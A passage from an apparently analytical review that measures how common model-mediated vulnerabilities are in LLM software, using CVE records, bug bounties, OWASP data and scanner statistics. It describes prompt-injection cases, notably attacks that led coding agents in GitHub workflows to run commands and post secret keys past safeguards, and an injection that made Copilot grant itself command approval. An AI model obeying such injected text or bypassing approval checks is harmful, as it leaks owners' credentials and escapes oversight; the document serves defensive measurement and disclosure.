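| System prompt leakage | 0 |
| Misinformation | 0 |

The numbers add up to more than 100 because 37 advisories had more than one label. Seven were labeled with prompt injection, improper output handling and excessive agency, all of which would also apply to an attack on the spreadsheet application.

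The sample of 100 advisories contains no system prompt leaks, although most chatbots in the app-store studies leaked their prompts. With a sample this size, such leaks could still make up nearly 4% of these records, but they are clearly rare.

### Supply chains and agent applications

*Demystifying LLM Supply Chain Vulnerabilities in the Wild* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) covers 529 flaws in 77 popular open-source projects used to build or run LLM systems. About two thirds of the flaws (348) came from huntr's reports, so the set is skewed towards projects that huntr's bounties cover.

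The team classified 431 of the 529 (81.5%) as traditional, most often path traversal (121). It called the other 98 "LLM-specific", but most of these don't need the model to act either. The largest group (54) involves unsafe handling of model files, prompt templates and datasets. Prompt injection led to a further flaw in only 24 cases (4.5%): code injection in 11, SQL injection in five, file manipulation in four, scripts injected into web pages in three and server-side request forgery in one.

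The share of flaws that meet Ma and colleagues' test appears much higher in software that gives a model tools. Shen and colleagues collected 221 flaws in 50 agent applications from CVE records, projects' own advisories and GitHub issues. In 52 of them (24%), the program passed the model's output to a tool without adequate checks. In seven more, a model's reply exploited a faulty parser, and in three, a browser ran a script that the model had written. These 62 flaws (28%) appear to meet the test.

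Shen and colleagues count 82 flaws (37.1%) as "agent-specific", a category in which they include mistakes in loading prompts, settings and reference documents. For example, LangChain had a component that gathered the pages listed in a website's sitemap. An attacker could add an internal address to the sitemap, and the component would fetch that page without involving the model.

Developers fixed 133 of the 221 flaws within 60 days, but 105 (47.5%) remained open or had fixes that didn't work. Of the 43 failed fixes, 24 were for flaws where model output reaches a tool. LangChain's PALChain, which solves problems by running Python that the model writes, shows why such flaws are hard to fix. The developers blocked a list of dangerous functions, then extended the list after researchers got around it, but researchers got around the longer list too. The developers eventually moved PALChain into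 a package labelled experimental. The original flaw and the two workarounds each received a CVE, so one unsafe design would appear as three vulnerabilities in a count of CVEs.

Automatic repair tools make similar mistakes. Ma and colleagues tested 20 combinations of coding agent and model. On average, these combinations repaired 26% of the model-mediated flaws, about 11 percentage points less than for other flaws in LLM software. For the LlamaIndex flaw in the table, one agent blocked the word "attach", which also broke harmless queries containing that word. The developers' fix used the database's permission system to forbid the dangerous action.

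### Why 1.4% and 18% can both be right

LiLCVE and the GitHub study seem to disagree by a factor of 13, but they divide by very different totals:

| Records | Total | Model has to act | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Libraries used by Hugging Face applications | 1,229 | 11 | 0.9% |
| LiLCVE, all records | 2,888 | 41 | 1.4% |
| LLM supply chain | 529 | 24 | 4.5% |
| GitHub advisories | 100 | 18 (labelled prompt injection) | 18% |
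| Agent applications | 221 | About 62 | 28% |
| LiLCVE, LLM-related records only | 116 | 41 | 35% |

Shifat and colleagues searched for LLM terms and then removed unrelated packages, whereas LiLCVE's 1.4% is a share of every recorded flaw in its 230 components. The two studies' counts of prompt injection flaws are similar, however. If 18% of all 260 relevant advisories in Shifat and colleagues' study involve prompt injection, that is about 47 (95% interval roughly 30 to 70), compared with 41 in LiLCVE. They may not be the same flaws, since the studies cover different packages and LiLCVE goes back to 2023.

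The tests also differ. An advisory can have the prompt injection label alongside several others, and the researchers didn't have to show that the attack fails without the model. Ma and colleagues did show this, and they excluded unclear cases. The 18% would probably be lower under a stricter test.

The 35% may be too high. Wang and colleagues found 348 flaws in LLM projects on huntr alone, so LiLCVE's 116 LLM-related records look incomplete. All 116 have a patch and working tests because the LiLCVE team also used them for its repair experiment, so it may have left out flaws without a known fix.

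### No field for the model's role

A GitHub advisory lists the affected package and versions, the severity, the type of weakness and whether a fix exists. It has no field for whether the attack involves a model, so each team had to work this out by reading.

A record's weakness type doesn't show whether the flaw involves a model, because the labels that MITRE recommends apply equally to software without one. Labels can also be wrong or missing. Shen and colleagues found a code injection flaw filed under missing authorisation, and relabelled all 221 flaws in their study by hand.

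Even people who read the full record can disagree about whether a flaw is LLM-specific or conventional. Shifat and colleagues use a template injection flaw in spacy-llm, a library that connects language models to text-processing software, as an example of model-mediated risk. Wang and colleagues class flaws of this kind as LLM-specific. But template injection normally runs the attacker's code when the program fills in the prompt, before the model has replied, so the flaw would probably count as conventional under Ma and colleagues' test. A new field for this classification would save researchers a lot of reading, but only if everyone filling it in used the same definition.

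### Twenty-four MCP vulnerabilities

Searching by keyword can also return many irrelevant records. For *Tracing MCP Security Vulnerabilities*, He, Patel and Wang (2026) searched for CVEs about the Model Context Protocol (MCP) and found 119 records from January 2025 to February 2026, of which 108 were valid and distinct. In 72 of these, "MCP" referred to something else, such as a term from chip packaging, Linux drivers or industrial control. After two more rounds of checks, 24 records remained.

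Eleven of the 24 flaws are in MCP servers, eight in the programs that connect to them and five in shared development kits. Command injection, path traversal and remote code execution make up two thirds of the flaws. He and colleagues note that attackers can exploit the server flaws without a model. For instance, a tool in Anthropic's Git server passed its inputs to the command line unchecked. An attacker could exploit this by controlling the connecting program or by using prompt injection to make an agent supply the malicious input.

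That complicates the line between conventional and model-mediated flaws. The Git flaw doesn't require a model, so it is conventional by the strict test. But many MCP servers run on a user's own computer, where an outsider may be able to reach them only through the agent. Ma and colleagues classified the mcp-markdownify-server flaw as model-mediated because they judged that the attack depends on the model choosing the tool or its inputs.

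The set of 24 is far from complete. Shi and colleagues found 35 flaws in MCP servers in the NVD alone, compared with 11 here, although the two studies may have stopped collecting data at different times. The number of records also depends on how much attention a project gets. *A Security Analysis of the OpenClaw AI Agent Framework* (2026) classifies 470 advisories for that one framework, more than the 295 that Shifat and colleagues found across GitHub's entire database.

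### How severe the recorded flaws are

Recorded flaws in AI software have higher severity ratings than software flaws in general. The figure for all CVEs comes from *SoK* (2026), a study of what language models can do in vulnerability research:

| Records | Critical | High or critical |
|---|---|---|
| All CVEs in 2025 | Not given | 46% |
| GitHub advisories mentioning LLMs | 20% | 65% |
| Agent applications | Not given | 74% |
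| Model-mediated flaws in LiLCVE | 51.2% | Not given |
| MCP flaws | 58% | 87.5% |

The last two rows rest on small numbers. LiLCVE's 51.2% is 21 flaws out of 41, with a 95% interval of 36% to 66%.

Ma and colleagues also report that model-mediated flaws are critical considerably more often than other flaws, but the abstract and body of their paper give different figures for the gap. In the abstract, the critical share of model-mediated flaws is 15.5 percentage points higher than that of other flaws in LLM software and 30.3 points higher than that of conventional flaws. In the body, the gaps are 28.8 and 35.1 points. The paper also gives 15.5 as a difference in repair rates, so the abstract may have mixed up two results.

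This doesn't show that a model makes a flaw worse. Almost half of LiLCVE's model-mediated flaws let an attacker run code, and such flaws usually get a high severity rating in any software. In the agent applications, code injection flaws averaged 9.2 out of 10 on the standard severity scale, compared with 7.9 for all flaws. None of these studies compares model-mediated code injection with ordinary code injection, which would be a fair comparison.

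### Known flaws on 63,243 internet services

Wang and colleagues also used their records to estimate how many services on the internet have a known flaw. They did this in four steps:

1. **Choose the flaws.** They picked 233 flaws that an attacker could exploit over a network, in 21 products.
2. **Find the services.** They gave each product a fingerprint, such as the page title "Open WebUI", and searched for it on FOFA, a search engine for internet-connected systems. Of 353,211 matches, 63,243 responded when contacted.
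3. **Read the version.** Many products report their version number at a fixed address, such as `/api/version`. Others include it in the page's HTML.
4. **Compare.** If an advisory listed that version as affected, the service counted as vulnerable.

By this method, 28,870 services (45.6%) had at least one known flaw that an attacker could exploit remotely. The rate varied greatly by product:

| Product | Live services | With a known flaw | Share |
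|---|---|---|---|
| Dify, for building LLM applications | 16,077 | 8,809 | 55% |
| Open WebUI, a chat interface | 15,873 | 12,097 | 76% |
| Ollama, for running models | 8,103 | 5,534 | 68% |
| Gradio, for building demonstration pages | 5,150 | 454 | 9% |
| RAGFlow, for searching documents | 1,535 | 1,288 | 84% |
| The other 16 products | 16,505 | 688 | 4% |

Dify, Open WebUI and Ollama account for 91.6% of the affected services. About 66% of the services running these three products are affected, compared with about 10% for the other 18 products combined. The overall rate of 45.6% therefore depends heavily on which products are included, and a serious new flaw in Gradio could raise it sharply.

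It also contains little about prompt injection. At most 24 of the 233 flaws can involve a manipulated model reply, according to the team's classification. The rest are conventional flaws or problems such as unsafe model files, and the usual fix is to install an update.

The researchers didn't attack any of the services, so they haven't confirmed that the flagged ones are vulnerable. Version matching can count a safe service as vulnerable if its operator has fixed the flaw without changing the version number, switched off the affected feature or restricted who can log in. An advisory may also list versions that don't have the flaw, and some matches may be decoys that security companies set up to attract attackers. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that matching can both flag safe services and miss vulnerable ones, but they didn't measure how often.

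The ClawHub census confirmed a risk in only about 3% of the skills it flagged for an outdated library. The error is probably much smaller here, because the flaws are in the products themselves rather than in libraries they may barely use.

Matching also misses services that hide their version or have a customised page title. It can't detect a flaw that nobody has recorded, such as the one that let several website chatbot plugins accept forged conversations for nearly two years.

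## What bug bounty programmes count and what never receives a CVE

A researcher who finds a flaw in a live product usually reports it to the vendor, often through a bug bounty programme. The vendor then decides whether to accept the report, what to pay and what to publish, and at any of these stages a finding can fail to reach a public database. By April 2026, for example, three companies had paid bounties for reports of the same kind of prompt injection attack on their coding agents without issuing a CVE or a public advisory.

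### Where findings drop out

- **Scope.** OpenAI's exclusion of model safety issues, for instance, leaves out most jailbreaks. A report that belongs in scope can also go to the wrong team. *Policy Pulse* (2026), a newsletter on vulnerability disclosure, describes an attack that leaked users' names, rough locations and prompts to an outsider. Adversa AI, the security company that found it, said the fix belonged in the software around the model. The newsletter warns that companies will misfile such reports if they send everything labelled "AI vulnerability" to a model-safety team. The developer, xAI, acknowledged this report in June 2026 but had sent no further reply 11 weeks later.
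- **Duplicates.** Programmes normally pay only the first person to report a flaw, and may close a report about something they already know. The known flaw can stay unfixed and unpublished.
- **Severity.** A vendor can agree that something happens but consider it too minor to count. Only two of the six chatbot platforms, for example, rated prompt leaks as vulnerabilities.
- **Private settlement.** The vendor pays, the researcher moves on, and neither publishes anything. Nobody outside can count these cases.
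- **Silent fixes.** Adversa's attack also worked on Google's Gemini, but much less often by August. Google may have fixed the problem deliberately, or a model update may have done so by accident.
- **No identifier.** A vendor can confirm a flaw without requesting a CVE. Ten vendors confirmed flaws that HouYi found, but a confirmation doesn't create a public record.

### Three bounties and no CVE

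The three bounties were for attacks on AI agents that run in GitHub workflows, the automated jobs that start when someone proposes a code change or reports an issue. *Comment And Control Prompt Injection Credential Theft* (Guan, 2026) describes attacks on Anthropic's Claude Code Security Review, Google's Gemini CLI Action and GitHub's Copilot agent. Guan found the Claude attack alone and worked with researchers from Johns Hopkins University on the other two.

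The Claude, Gemini and Copilot agents all read text that outsiders can write, such as the title of a proposed change, while they have access to secret keys. The attacker's text made the agents run commands and post the keys where the attacker could read them. The Claude and Gemini workflows could start without the project's owners doing anything. With Copilot, someone had to assign the attacker's issue to the agent, but the malicious instructions were invisible on the page. Copilot also had three more safeguards against key theft, and Guan got past all of them.

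SecurityWeek's *Claude Code, Gemini CLI, GitHub Copilot Agents Vulnerable to Prompt Injection* reports that all three companies confirmed the findings. They responded differently:

| Company | Bounty | Assessment | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | $100 | Critical (9.4 out of 10) | Blocked one command and updated the documentation |
| Google | $1,337 | Accepted, with no published severity | Added protective instructions to the system prompt |
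| GitHub | $500 | Known architectural limitation | Said it was exploring further restrictions |

The smallest payment was for a flaw that its vendor rated 9.4 out of 10, so bounty amounts are a poor guide to severity. GitHub's payment also depended on Guan's persistence. GitHub first closed the report as a known issue that it couldn't reproduce, then reopened it after Guan used Copilot's code to show that the safeguards were supposed to prevent this kind of theft.

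Lyons (2026), in *Agents hooked into GitHub can steal creds*, reported on April 15 that none of the companies had assigned a CVE or published an advisory, and none answered Lyons's questions. Guan objected that some users had pinned their workflows to a vulnerable version and might never learn that it is vulnerable.

How much this matters depends on the product. The Copilot agent runs on GitHub's own infrastructure, so its users have no version to update. The setup example in Anthropic's *Claude Code Security Review* documentation always fetches the latest version, so anyone who copied it would have received the change automatically, but users who had chosen a fixed version would not have.

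Even updating may not have been enough. Guan says other commands can do the same job as the one Anthropic blocked, although according to SecurityWeek he didn't attempt a full bypass after the fix. Google gave its agent new instructions but didn't change its tools. The most useful advice is to give the agent fewer tools and secrets, or to approve each outside contribution before the agent reads it.

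Anthropic recommends such approval in its documentation and warns there that the tool is "not hardened against prompt injection attacks". But a company that checks its software against vulnerability databases would miss a warning that appears only in documentation.

### A related flaw that did receive a CVE

Nine days after Lyons's report, Google published an advisory for Gemini CLI and its GitHub workflow. The GitHub Advisory Database's *Gemini CLI* (2026) describes two problems, with a combined severity of 10 out of 10:

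- When Gemini CLI ran unattended, it automatically trusted the folder it was working in and loaded settings from it. If the folder held an outsider's proposed change, a malicious settings file could run code on the machine.
- In a mode that skips approval, Gemini CLI ignored the owner's detailed list of permitted commands. If the owner had allowed even one harmless command, a prompt injection could run others.

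Under Ma and colleagues' test, the first problem is conventional and the second is model-mediated. The advisory credits researchers from Novee Security and Pillar Security, who reported through Google's bounty programme. It doesn't credit Guan's team, so the advisory probably resulted from separate reports.

The CVE followed two months later, on June 24. Google Cloud's *Unauthenticated Remote Code Execution in Gemini CLI CI/CD Workflows* (2026) describes only the malicious settings file and never mentions prompt injection. It lists one weakness type, improper input validation, while the advisory also lists two kinds of command injection. Searching CVE descriptions for prompt injection would therefore miss this flaw, and a count of CVEs would combine two problems into one.

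A vulnerability with a single CVE can affect many projects. Isbarov and colleagues found about 1,600 public workflow files that referred to the Gemini action in September 2026, though they didn't determine how many had run a vulnerable version.

All three vendors' products have received CVEs for other flaws. Willison's *The Summer of Johann* lists CVE-2025-53773 for GitHub Copilot, in which a prompt injection made the assistant edit a settings file so that it could run commands without approval. Expel's *The AI CVE exploitation evidence story* lists several for Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, and gives the version to install for each.

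Most of these flaws are specific mistakes that the vendor can correct in a new version. Guan's attacks exploit the more general weakness of an agent that reads strangers' text while it has access to powerful tools and secrets. No single patch removes that weakness without also removing much of what the agent can do. This probably explains why the vendors treated the cases differently, and it fits GitHub's description of the problem as an architectural limitation. It excuses Anthropic less, because Anthropic did change its tool and could have published an advisory about the older versions.

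### What the CVE rules leave out

Organisations called CVE Numbering Authorities (CNAs) assign CVE numbers. Many vendors are CNAs for their own products, and the CNA with the most appropriate scope gets the first chance to decide whether to assign a number. If it offers no way to request one without accepting restrictive terms, it loses that right and the researcher can ask another CNA.

The CVE Program's *CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) Operational Rules* (2026) took effect in their current version on August 25. They came too late to govern the cases above, and they don't apply to existing records, but they show how CNAs should treat similar reports now. If a vendor says its product has a vulnerability, other CNAs should normally agree. In other cases, the CNA has to judge. Applied to findings like those in the academic studies, the rules suggest these results:

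| Finding | Relevant rule | Likely result |
|---|---|---|
| A jailbreak gets past a model's safety training | Bypassing inherently imperfect detection or mitigation normally doesn't count | No CVE |
| A chatbot reveals harmless instructions | A vulnerability must have a security impact | No CVE |
| Someone runs up a vendor's model bill through heavy use | Brute-force exhaustion doesn't count, but the lack of a common defence may | Uncertain |
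| A skill's author wrote it to steal passwords | General-purpose malicious code never counts | No CVE |
| An attacker takes over an honest skill and makes it malicious | A product that someone has made malicious may count | Uncertain |
| An honest skill lets a web page run commands | The attacker gains access | Eligible |

The first row is the most open to argument. Safety training and prompt injection filters look like inherently imperfect safeguards, but the rule makes an exception for a technique that is "fundamentally ineffective". A researcher could argue that a sentence in the prompt telling the model to reject risky requests falls under this exception. If the injection also gives the attacker new access, the report doesn't depend on the failed safeguard.

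The rules on default settings matter for cases like Anthropic's. CNAs should treat a default as a vulnerability if it enables direct exploitation, or if its effects are surprising or poorly documented. They may exempt defaults that are consistently well documented and widely known. A prominent warning about prompt injection can therefore help a vendor argue that its product has no vulnerability, even though the attack still works. That argument would be weaker if the vendor added the warning only after someone reported the attack.

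Hosted services are another large gap in CVE data. In August 2026 CISA, the US government's cybersecurity agency, told federal agencies that the CVE programme is "not a comprehensive list of cybersecurity vulnerabilities". *Policy Pulse* reports that CISA said web application flaws are often unique to one service's configuration and wouldn't qualify for a CVE, but that agencies should fix them anyway. Many of the live products in the academic studies fit this description. A custom chatbot with a badly written prompt is a single configuration on someone else's platform, and other organisations have no copy to update.

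Hosted products can still get CVEs. CIRCL (2026), which runs a public vulnerability database, lists a late 2026 record for Kiro Web, a hosted coding product from Amazon. Malicious content could run commands in a customer's hosted development environment when the agent repeated it back to the user. The record gives a date, October 30, instead of a version number, and includes a statement that customers don't need to do anything.

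The Kiro Web flaw is model-mediated, because the agent has to repeat the malicious content. The record lists models the attack may work with, including DeepSeek v3.2 and GLM-5. One of the record's two weakness types is CWE-1427, a label for unsafe input to a language model's prompt. Model-mediated flaws would be much easier to count if more records were this detailed.

### Why more bounty reports don't mean more vulnerable applications

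Bounty programmes can count submissions, valid reports, payments or affected products. None of these is the share of applications with a flaw. Guan's findings show how much the choice of unit matters:

| Unit | Count |
|---|---|
| Attack patterns | 1 |
| Products affected | 3 |
| Bounties paid | 3, worth $1,937 in total |
| CVEs by mid-April 2026 | 0 |
| Repositories exposed | Unknown |

The last row is unknown partly because GitHub normally withholds a repository's secrets from changes that outsiders propose from their own copies. Some repositories override this protection, but nobody has published how many of these also run a vulnerable agent.

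Growth in valid reports is just as hard to interpret. If each flawed application produces one report, then:

valid reports = applications × prevalence × share of flaws found, reported and accepted

Suppose a programme covers 1,000 applications in its first year, of which 100 (10%) have a flaw, and researchers find and report a tenth of the flaws, giving ten valid reports. The next year the programme covers 2,000 applications, of which 150 (7.5%) have a flaw, and better tools let researchers find and report 40% of the flaws, giving 60 valid reports. The number of reports has grown sixfold even though the share of applications with a flaw has fallen by a quarter.

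AI tools make this kind of growth likely. Participants at a July 2026 forum held by the CVE Program (2026) described rising numbers of reports at every stage from first review to repair, and stressed that more vulnerabilities don't automatically mean more risk. The programme's *Frontier AI Researcher CVE Numbering Authorities (CNAs) Pilot* proposes a pilot that would give leading AI companies a role in numbering the flaws they discover. These flaws, found with AI in any kind of software, could greatly increase the number of CVEs without changing how many LLM-integrated applications are vulnerable.

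A total for "AI vulnerabilities" can also mix conventional flaws with ones that depend on the model's output. *New, old and new-old web vulnerabilities in the Era of LLMs* (Nastaj, 2024) describes five flaws reported on huntr, whose component list LiLCVE used. All five had CVEs. Three required the model to produce text that the application then handled unsafely. The other two, in AnythingLLM and ChuanhuChatGPT, let an attacker read files through ordinary web requests.

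Nastaj chose the most interesting reports, so three out of five can't be treated as a general rate. The examples still show that model-mediated flaws can go from a bounty report to a CVE when the software is open source and the mistake is specific. Bounties also direct attention to the products they cover. A small shop with a chatbot plugin is unlikely to run a bounty programme, so flaws in its chatbot would rarely appear in any bounty platform's totals.

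### OWASP's explanation for the low public count

OWASP (2026) again ranked prompt injection first in the new edition of its Top 10 for LLM Applications, published on August 3. Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* (2026) reports that prompt injection would not have made the list if OWASP had used only recorded incidents.

The 2026 OWASP LLM Top 10 was the first edition to use incident data. According to Invicti's *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026), an article by a web security company, OWASP collected 7,714 incidents from public vulnerability databases and found enough detail to classify 6,639 of them. Practitioners' votes made up three quarters of each risk's score, and the incident data made up the rest. Prompt injection scored high enough in the vote to stay first.

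OWASP attributes the gap to a "defense effect": "Teams fight injection hard, so fewer clean exploits reach a public database". If so, the public count understates a risk that companies spend a lot of money to contain.

Defences probably prevent some attacks, as the tests of planted web instructions and hardened prompts suggest. But Guan's attacks succeeded against three major vendors and received no CVE, so strong defences can't be the only reason for the low count. Flaws also go uncounted because vendors don't assign identifiers, or because a record describes the code execution and omits the injection that caused it. OWASP's incident count doesn't distinguish between these explanations.

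A low count also isn't evidence of high risk by itself, since it could mean that defences worked, vendors didn't publish, or few attackers tried. Ranking prompt injection first has to be justified by other evidence, such as the judgement of the practitioners who voted and tests in which researchers carried out attacks.

It is also unclear exactly what OWASP counted. ReversingLabs, another security company, quotes the engineer Advait Patel as saying that the incident data shows what has caused real-world harm. But a vulnerability database mostly lists flaws that someone could exploit, whether or not anyone has.

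OWASP's results also differ sharply from those of Shifat and colleagues. Misinformation ranked near the top in OWASP's data but never appeared in Shifat and colleagues' sample. Prompt injection was one of the more common labels in their sample but fell outside OWASP's top ten. The two projects must have used very different records or classified them differently. If OWASP gave each incident only one category, for instance, it could have recorded only excessive agency when a prompt injection made an agent delete files. Excessive agency rose from sixth place to third.

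## Why the estimates differ

OWASP's practitioners and its incident data disagree about prompt injection, and the academic studies appear to disagree with each other even more. Five results show the range:

| Study | Positives | Unit and population | What counts as a positive | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues, HouYi | 31 of 36 (86%) | Live applications from an online directory | Carries out any of five unwanted requests | Exploited |
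| Liu and colleagues, LLMSmith | 17 of 51 (33%) | Live applications that looked likely to run generated code | Runs an attacker's commands or database query | Exploited |
| He and colleagues, TaintP2X | 75 of 4,772 (1.6%) | Popular Python repositories with a model and a sensitive function | The model's reply can reach the function unchecked | Flagged, with seven flaws confirmed |
| Wang and colleagues | 28,870 of 63,243 (45.6%) | Internet services running one of 21 products | Reports a version with a known flaw | Inferred from version numbers |
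| Ma and colleagues, LiLCVE | 41 of 2,888 (1.4%) | Recorded flaws in 230 open-source components | The attack works only if the model acts | Confirmed by reading the record |

The first four results are shares of applications, repositories or services, while the last is a share of recorded flaws, so it can't directly contradict the others. Suppose 86 of 100 applications have one model-mediated flaw each, and every application also has 60 conventional flaws. A database that recorded every flaw would list 86 model-mediated flaws and 6,000 conventional ones. The model-mediated share would be 1.4%, even though 86% of applications have such a flaw. Sixty conventional flaws is a lot for a small chatbot, but with ten each the share would still be only 8%.

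The first four studies also measure different things. HouYi counts a writing assistant as vulnerable if it produces a sorting program on request, but the other three studies would not.

### The definition of harm

A lenient definition of harm raises the measured success rate, often by a lot. Cui and colleagues measured this effect most cleanly because they used the same rebuilt applications and attack instructions for every injected task. On Llama 3, tasks that broke no usage policy succeeded 48% of the time, compared with 13% for prohibited tasks.

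Those averages combine tasks with very different success rates. Of the 99 prohibited tasks, 32 never succeeded on Llama 3, while eight succeeded more than half the time and the most successful reached 66%. A researcher who tested only a handful of these tasks could have reported almost any rate between 0% and 66%.

Models were relatively unlikely to refuse HouYi's requests. Even its "spam" request was only for an email inviting people to register on a website. The 86% figure would probably have been lower if the team had requested things that models learn to refuse.

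### The choice of targets

Selecting risky targets also raises the measured rate. LLMSmith's team did this openly, but the effect is less obvious in the 45.6% figure for internet services. Wang and colleagues started with 567 open-source projects but searched the internet for only 21, all of which had at least one known, remotely exploitable flaw. This excluded services built on products without such a flaw, so the 45.6% mostly measures how slowly people update products that are known to need updates.

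TaintP2X's requirement of a sensitive function also raised its rate, while its minimum of 50 stars may have lowered it.

### Detector error

Errors by a scanner can push a rate either way. Its sensitivity is another name for its recall, and its specificity is the share of sound applications that it correctly leaves alone. The observed rate includes both real flaws and false alarms:

observed rate = true rate × sensitivity + (1 − true rate) × (1 − specificity)

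Rearranging this gives a correction that epidemiologists also use for imperfect medical tests:

true rate = (observed rate + specificity − 1) ÷ (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

The table below shows hypothetical results from scanning 10,000 applications. The scanner has a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 95%, so it wrongly flags one in 20 applications that are not vulnerable.

| True rate | Flawed applications flagged | Sound applications flagged | Observed rate | Share of flags that are real |
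|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 80 | 495 | 5.75% | 14% |
| 10% | 800 | 450 | 12.5% | 64% |
| 60% | 4,800 | 200 | 50% | 96% |

When the flaw is rare, false alarms swamp the real cases and the observed rate is almost six times too high. When the flaw is common, missed cases matter more and the observed rate is too low. For the first row, the correction recovers the true rate:

(0.0575 + 0.95 − 1) ÷ (0.80 + 0.95 − 1) = 0.0075 ÷ 0.75 = 1%

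But when flaws are rare, the correction is very sensitive to small errors in the assumed specificity. If the researchers wrongly believed that the specificity was 96%, they would calculate a true rate of 2.3%, and if they believed it was 94%, they would get a negative number.

Specificity also has to be estimated for the whole population being scanned. In TaintP2X's tests, the complete scanner correctly dismissed 145 of 181 false candidates, or 80%. Putting 80% into the formula with the observed 1.6% gives an impossible negative rate, because those 181 were hard cases in which data tracking had already found a suspicious path. Most of the 4,772 repositories had no such path. If about 24 of the 75 flagged repositories were false alarms, an estimate based on the scanner's precision, the specificity across all repositories was about 99.5%. With a sensitivity of 77%, the formula then gives 1.4%,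 the same as the earlier rough correction.

He et al. also tested how stable the language model's judgements were. Three experts reviewed 100 of the paths the model had assessed and mostly agreed with it (a kappa of 0.85, where 1 is perfect agreement). Replacing DeepSeek-V3 with other models left at least 91% of the judgements unchanged. The expert review is the better evidence, because different models can make the same mistake.

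Attack success rates judged by language models need the same correction. Cui and colleagues' judge was 92% accurate. If it was equally accurate on successes and failures, the correction would raise the 62.3% success rate for simple attacks with permitted tasks on real GPT instructions to 65%, and lower the 11.2% rate for complex attacks with prohibited tasks to about 4%. The lowest rate in that study, 4.7%, would become negative, so the judge must have been better than 92% at recognising failures, but low success rates still warrant more caution than high ones.

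Many of the surveys can't be corrected for false positives because they don't include a measured specificity. This applies to the 86% of MCP servers that Kumar and colleagues' tools flagged and to Padilla's automatic findings.

### Repeated attempts

More attempts raise the share of applications that fail at least once. HouYi made five requests five times each, or 25 attempts per application. If each attempt had an independent 5% chance of success, 72% of applications would count as vulnerable (1 − 0.95²⁵). HouYi's results were much more consistent than that, so repetition probably explains little of the 86% vulnerability rate it reported.

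Real attackers can also try again, so counting repeated attempts isn't a mistake, but the result isn't comparable with a share of single attempts.

### The model and its age

The choice of model can change a result completely. *Analysis of LLMs Against Prompt Injection and Jailbreak Attacks* (2026) describes a test of the same 94 prompts on ten small open models:

| Model | Successful prompts out of 94 | Share |
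|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 1.7B | 67 | 71% |
| Gemma 3 1B | 59 | 63% |
| DeepSeek-R1 1.5B | 32 | 34% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 29 | 31% |
| Six models with 3 to 7 billion parameters | 0 each | 0% |

The six zeros probably don't hold in general. Cui and colleagues' simple attacks worked 40% of the time on Llama 3 8B, a larger model than any of the ten. The two studies probably used different prompts and standards for success. Even so, results for the four smallest models ranged from 31% to 71%, which shows that the model alone can make a large difference.

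The live tests with HouYi and LLMSmith date from 2023, and attacks that worked then often fail against newer models, so the measured rates are probably too high for the same products today. But products have gained tools since then, so an attack that still works may do more damage.

A flaw stays in a vulnerability database after everyone has installed the fix, so LiLCVE's 41 flaws show what people have found since 2023, not what attackers can exploit now.

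### Components, deployments and pairs

Counting deployments gives more weight to popular software, which can raise or lower the rate. The forged-conversation flaw affected eight chatbot plugins but about 7,800 websites, and a fix to one plugin reduced the number of affected sites by more than half.

Wang and colleagues' results can be counted in at least three ways. They looked for 233 flaws and found 28,870 affected services and 133,411 pairs of a service and a flaw, or about 4.6 flaws per affected service. Over 70% of the pairs involved a flaw of high or critical severity, but this doesn't mean that 70% of services had one, since a single neglected server can contribute many pairs.

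The paper uses the wrong denominator when it states that 35.5% of all pairs put model files at risk. It counts 28,862 such pairs, which is 35.5% of the 81,294 pairs that threaten some important resource but 21.6% of all 133,411 pairs.

### Selection bias in vulnerability records

Filters on disclosure lower the number of records more for some software than for others. Wang and colleagues found recorded flaws that met their criteria in only 77 of 567 projects. The other 490 projects may be more secure, or nobody may have looked at them closely.

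Bounties partly determine where people look for flaws. About two thirds of the flaws in that study came from huntr. Tools for logging and managing models averaged 11.3 recorded flaws per affected project, while agent frameworks averaged 3.4. Plugins and tool-calling software had only four flaws in total. Some of this difference may be real, because many logging tools are full web applications, where accounts and permissions can be implemented incorrectly. But agent frameworks let models run code, and LLMSmith's search found 20 flaws in 11 frameworks, so agent frameworks had probably also received less attention.

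The estimates also differ because flaws take time to surface. Shifat and colleagues cite an analysis of 1,396 vulnerability reports for Python packages, in which this often took more than three years. LLM-integrated applications became common only in 2023, so many of their flaws may not have surfaced yet. This delay would affect model-mediated flaws more than conventional ones, since a lot of conventional code is much older.

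Records may also favour flaws that are easy to fix. About 80% of the advisories that Shifat and colleagues collected already had a fix. Ma and colleagues found that developers' patches for model-mediated flaws changed a median of 43 lines of code, compared with 14 for other flaws in LLM software. If maintainers prefer to publish once they have a patch, flaws that are harder to fix will appear in the records later or not at all.

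LiLCVE has an additional filter because Ma and colleagues searched for the names of open-source components in the database fields that list affected products. A company's hosted chatbot therefore could not appear in the results, however serious its flaws.

### A simple model of the records

The effect of unequal recording is easy to calculate:

model-mediated share of records = (M × a) ÷ (M × a + C × b)

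If model-mediated flaws are less likely than conventional ones to get a record, their share of a database will be smaller than their actual share. Suppose there are 1,000 flaws of each type, and that 2% of the model-mediated ones and 50% of the conventional ones get a record. The database then has 20 model-mediated flaws and 500 conventional ones, so the model-mediated share is 3.8% instead of 50%.

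These inputs are only illustrative, and the real recording probabilities are unknown. Very different inputs would produce exactly the same database:

| Actual model-mediated flaws | Actual conventional flaws | Probability of a record (model-mediated / conventional) | Records | Model-mediated share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 2% / 50% | 20 and 500 | 3.8% |
| 40 | 1,000 | 50% / 50% | 20 and 500 | 3.8% |
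| 5,000 | 1,000 | 0.4% / 50% | 20 and 500 | 3.8% |

Model-mediated flaws are as common as conventional ones in the first row, rare in the second and dominant in the third. The records alone are not enough to distinguish these three situations.

LiLCVE has 69 conventional flaws for each model-mediated one, but most of the conventional flaws are in software unrelated to LLMs. Among the records for LLM software, the ratio is only 1.8 to 1. If the two types were equally common, conventional flaws would have to be 69 times as likely to get a record to produce the first ratio, but only 1.8 times as likely to produce the second. The case for a huge undercount of model-mediated flaws therefore depends on including software unrelated to LLMs.

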